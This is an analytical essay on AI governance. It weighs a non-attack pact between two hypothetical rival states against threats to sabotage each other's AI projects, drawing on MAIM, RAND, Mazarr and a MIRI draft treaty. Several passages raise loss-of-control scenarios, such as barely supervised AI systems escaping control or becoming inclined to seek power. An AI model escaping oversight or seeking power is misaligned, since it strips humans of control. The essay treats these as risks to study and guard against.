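Mazarr's version of the promise would not bring this openness, because he would also hide, disperse and harden parts of the American AI industry. Barnett and Scher, by contrast, ask whether countries could agree not to put data centres in bunkers or on submarines, and whether world powers could start tracking the location of all AI chips. Without early agreements against secrecy, they say, countries may be unable to trust each other not to run secret AI projects. If a non-attack understanding were meant to make AI projects easier to see, it would therefore need a separate agreement on openness.

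A promise not to attack might do more to help talks on safety. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that rivals could work together on methods for controlling AI, preventing severe misuse and helping societies adapt. Threats of sabotage would make some of this cooperation harder. For example, Arden would hesitate to explain how its training runs fail to a government that might use the information to sabotage them.

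One concern in the same paper is that a long standoff might make AI systems more inclined to seek power, because each country would want to train them to watch its rival and push back against it. But a standoff that slowed AI down would also give researchers more time to learn how to control it. The paper reaches no conclusion about which effect would be larger.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect threats to encourage cooperation. They argue that wary rivals would not accept a halt without a system for detecting and stopping violations, and that states will not rush to build one without a strong reason. The evidence for this is mixed. The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests followed a crisis that had frightened both sides. The American and Chinese talks on AI in 2026 began without a comparable crisis, but have produced no publicly known means of verification.

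### What the promise might protect

Suppose a laboratory in Arden hands its research over to AI systems and hardly supervises them. Borea finds out and fears that the systems will escape control. If Borea has promised not to sabotage Arden's AI, it can ask Arden to intervene, or it can impose sanctions or break the promise. The promise would then protect the kind of project that most needs to be stopped.

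Hendrycks and Khoja argue that threats are useful even against a government determined to race. A threat makes Arden pay for defences, and if it is aimed only at the riskiest methods, it also gives Arden a reason to choose safer ones. If Arden refuses to negotiate and fortifies its sites, Borea learns something about Arden's intentions.

How much a promise would weaken this restraint depends on what governments expect to gain from racing. *Against racing to AGI* models the case for racing as a game in which each country gets 3 if both hold back and 4 if it races alone. If the threat of sabotage reduced the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2, each country would do better to hold back as long as the other did. A promise not to attack would remove that reason to hold back.

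In the paper's own version, racing alone has a payoff of only 3, on the assumption that the winner probably could not dominate everyone else. A country that expects its rival to hold back then gains nothing by racing, even if nobody threatens it. But if it expects its rival to race, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, but they suggest that a non-attack promise would be safer if leaders were already sceptical about what they could win and each had some assurance that the other was holding back.

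RAND's game-theory study similarly finds that adding shared dangers, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* is more pessimistic, arguing that both governments may understand that a system is unsafe and launch it anyway because they are more afraid of the other side getting there first. A warning about AI would not be enough to restrain leaders who thought that way.

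A promise would also tend to favour the leading country. If Arden is a year ahead and both governments keep their word, Borea gives up one way of closing the gap. But the promise could also protect Borea, because a leader may use sabotage to stay ahead. *Against racing to AGI* lists slowing down competitors as one of the two priorities of a country that decides to race. A trailing country with poor defences might therefore get more protection from the promise than the leader would.

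A country that promised not to attack might conclude that it had no acceptable way to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. An understanding that ruled out sabotage but not theft would still leave it the option of stealing models.

Keeping the promise could have a similar effect. Suppose Borea's hackers give up their access to Arden's data centres, and Arden keeps improving its defences. If a real emergency came several years later, Borea might have no option left but missiles. *Against racing to AGI* warns of this unstable situation and notes that it could arise even if only some of the rivals lacked a milder option.

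### Is threatening sabotage coercive?

Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes "self-defense for aggression". They argue that the bid for total dominance is unilateral and coercive, and that a country threatening to sabotage it is trying to preserve a balance of power.

The reply is persuasive if the rival is seeking dominance. But the government making the threat usually has to judge whether that is true from incomplete evidence. If Borea threatens a project that Arden started for commercial reasons, Borea may sincerely believe that it is defending itself, even though Arden has done nothing to justify the threat. A threat can also be both coercive and defensive, as nuclear deterrence is. So the objection explains why Arden might resist a rule that let Borea decide alone, but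 it doesn't show that threatening sabotage is wrong.

Hendrycks and Khoja also reply, more broadly, that their critics blame MAIM for dangers that would exist without it. In their view, governments racing towards superintelligence would misjudge each other and might attack too early even if nobody had proposed a doctrine of deterrence. They argue that MAIM would at least have governments discuss in advance what they would not tolerate and explain their threats, whereas without it attacks would come as a surprise.

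A non-attack understanding might also help, but it has to be believable. Mazarr would support it by making an attack pointless. If Arden's AI industry could survive sabotage and Arden could still retaliate, Borea would gain little by breaking its promise. Frelinger and Mueller's resilience plan has a similar aim, and Mueller co-wrote the original RAND objection.

Mazarr would therefore see Arden's bunker as a data centre that nobody is tempted to attack, while Hendrycks and Khoja warn that others could see such hardening as a drastic escalation. Arden could reduce this suspicion by letting foreign inspectors in, but it would then have to trust them with information about its defences.

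### Sabotage as a way to enforce a halt

Barnett and Scher think that a standoff based on the threat of sabotage might lead to a coordinated halt. The halt would last only if each country could discover a forbidden project and stop it in time. Suppose Arden needs three months to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. If Borea would take two months to notice and another two to disrupt the work, it would be a month too late to stop Arden.

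The two countries could gain time by being more open with each other. They could also dismantle data centres or delete their most capable models, so that a secret project would take longer, although it would be hard to prove that no copy of a model survived. After these steps, they would have much of what a halt requires, including ways to monitor AI development and stop violators. Barnett and Scher would welcome that result, but they ask whether sabotage could work repeatedly, since each side may repair the weaknesses that earlier attacks revealed.

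*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would still allow sabotage after a halt begins. Members would first use diplomacy and economic sanctions against a violator. If these failed, an article headed "Protective Actions" would allow a member to sabotage the forbidden project, seize its equipment or carry out a military strike. The member would need "credible evidence", and its action would have to be necessary and proportionate.

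Members could also act against countries outside the treaty, because its drafters consider superintelligence a threat to everyone wherever it is built. The drafters count protection from such action among the benefits of joining. A member that accepted monitoring could make and own AI chips without provoking the others. This would amount to a promise not to attack countries that obeyed the rules.

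"Credible evidence" is a loose standard for an action that might start a war, but the draft also includes a much milder remedy. If monitors could not be confident that a group of chips was doing only permitted work, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. The treaty's executive council might also be able to disable chips remotely. A suspicious government could ask for a shutdown before it considered sabotage.

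Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, would let each rival destroy the other's newer chips if a deal collapsed. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to do this. Each country could hold a kill switch for computing capacity that the other built after the deal. Or each could build new data centres in a third country (Mongolia for the United States, Canada for China), where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone.

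Using the kill switch after a breach would not violate a non-attack understanding, because both governments would have consented in advance. It would also be much less dangerous than a missile strike. However, a frightened government might use its switch before the other could, and a hacker might operate it. The other plan would need a host country willing to let a foreign power destroy buildings on its territory.

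### Restraint up to a danger line

As a compromise, Arden and Borea could agree not to attack each other's AI programmes until one of them crossed a set line. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a related treaty that would restrict AI development only when models came close to being able to threaten the whole world. Under Arden and Borea's understanding, crossing the line would also free the other side to attack.

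Both governments would have to know where the line was. MIRI lists a clearly communicated red line among the conditions for deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja tolerate more ambiguity but still reject a threshold as vague as "AGI". The line would also have to depend on something others could detect. A limit on computing power would be easier to police than one on progress, for the reasons AI Frontiers gave, but it would catch some harmless projects and miss a dangerous one that used better methods.

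If each government judged whether the other had kept to the terms, the promise could fail even without bad faith. Suppose Arden has a 5 per cent chance of crossing the line each year. Borea's spies would notice a real crossing 80 per cent of the time, but would also mistakenly report one in 10 per cent of the years without one. Only about 30 per cent of their reports would be correct. If every report ended the promise, Arden would have about a 41 per cent chance of losing its protection within five years even if it never crossed the line.

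Inspectors could improve these figures. If they cleared nine out of ten false reports and confirmed nine out of ten real ones, about 79 per cent of the confirmed reports would be correct. Arden's chance of wrongly losing its protection over five years would fall to about 5 per cent. But the spies and inspectors together would still miss 28 per cent of real crossings.

A joint committee of the two governments would have trouble reaching a verdict because the accused government could block it. Outside experts would be more neutral, but they would need access to the laboratory's records and staff. Even the laboratory might not know what its systems were doing, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

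The two governments could agree that if Arden refused an inspection, it would have to switch off the suspected site, and that Borea's promise would lapse only if Arden refused to do that too. Borea would then not have to prove what was happening inside a building it could not enter. Arden might still have an innocent reason to refuse, such as military work on the same machines, so it would need to keep such work away from any site it wanted protected.

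If the exception were so broad that ordinary AI development was bound to trigger it within a year or two, the promise would give Arden very little, and Borea could prepare its attack in the meantime. A narrower exception would remove protection only from the site or project that triggered it, and would restore protection once the work had stopped. Borea could not then use one suspicious training run as an excuse to cut power to every data centre in Arden.

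The promise could also require Borea to give notice before attacking, say 14 days, so that Arden could stop the project. If dangerous progress took many months, that delay would do Borea little harm. If AI could improve itself to superintelligence within two weeks, Arden might finish before the notice expired. Borea would then want an exception for emergencies, and would probably claim an emergency whenever it was frightened enough to attack.

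### Facts and attitudes to risk

Some of these disagreements concern facts, though nobody may be able to settle them before governments have to choose.

| Question | Answer that favours a non-attack promise | Answer that favours a threat |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly would superintelligence change the balance of power? | Gradually and unevenly, according to Mazarr | Perhaps very suddenly, once AI does AI research, according to Hendrycks and Khoja |
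| Could the first country to build it dominate everyone else? | Perhaps not, since rivals could steal the model or keep their nuclear weapons | Probably, through weapons that others could not match |
| Could a rival recognise a dangerous project in time? | Often not, so attacks would be based on guesses | Yes, if countries improve monitoring |
| What would make governments accept inspections? | Reassurance that inspectors were not choosing targets | Fear of sabotage |

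Wildeford and Delaney raise the doubts about dominance listed in the second row. Both are also sceptical of MAIM, but someone could share their doubts about dominance without trusting a promise not to attack. Delaney separates the argument for MAIM into successive claims, which is helpful because two people can reject it at different steps and want different policies.

Leaders' beliefs may matter as much as the facts. In a RAND mathematical model of the race, a country decides whether to accelerate by weighing the benefits it perceives in being first against the risks it perceives in hurrying. If Borea wrongly believes that Arden is about to dominate it, better evidence might prevent an attack, but only if Borea trusts the people who provide it.

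Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose two advisers in Borea agree that under mutual threats of sabotage there is a 2 per cent chance of war each year and a 1 per cent chance of losing control of AI. They also agree that a promise not to attack would cut the chance of war to 0.5 per cent but raise the chance of losing control to 2 per cent. One adviser thinks losing control would be about as bad as a war, and recommends the promise. The other thinks it would be more than one and a half times as bad, because it could kill everyone, and recommends keeping the threat.

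Barnett and Scher's view is close to the second adviser's. They consider every future they describe unacceptably dangerous except a coordinated halt, so a promise that made an AI race more peaceful would not satisfy them unless it also helped end the race. Mazarr wants the United States to keep investing in AI so it does not fall behind, and would rely on resilience to limit the damage when something goes wrong. More evidence about sabotage might narrow their disagreement with Mazarr about whether threats work, but all three would still have to decide how much risk from AI itself is tolerable.
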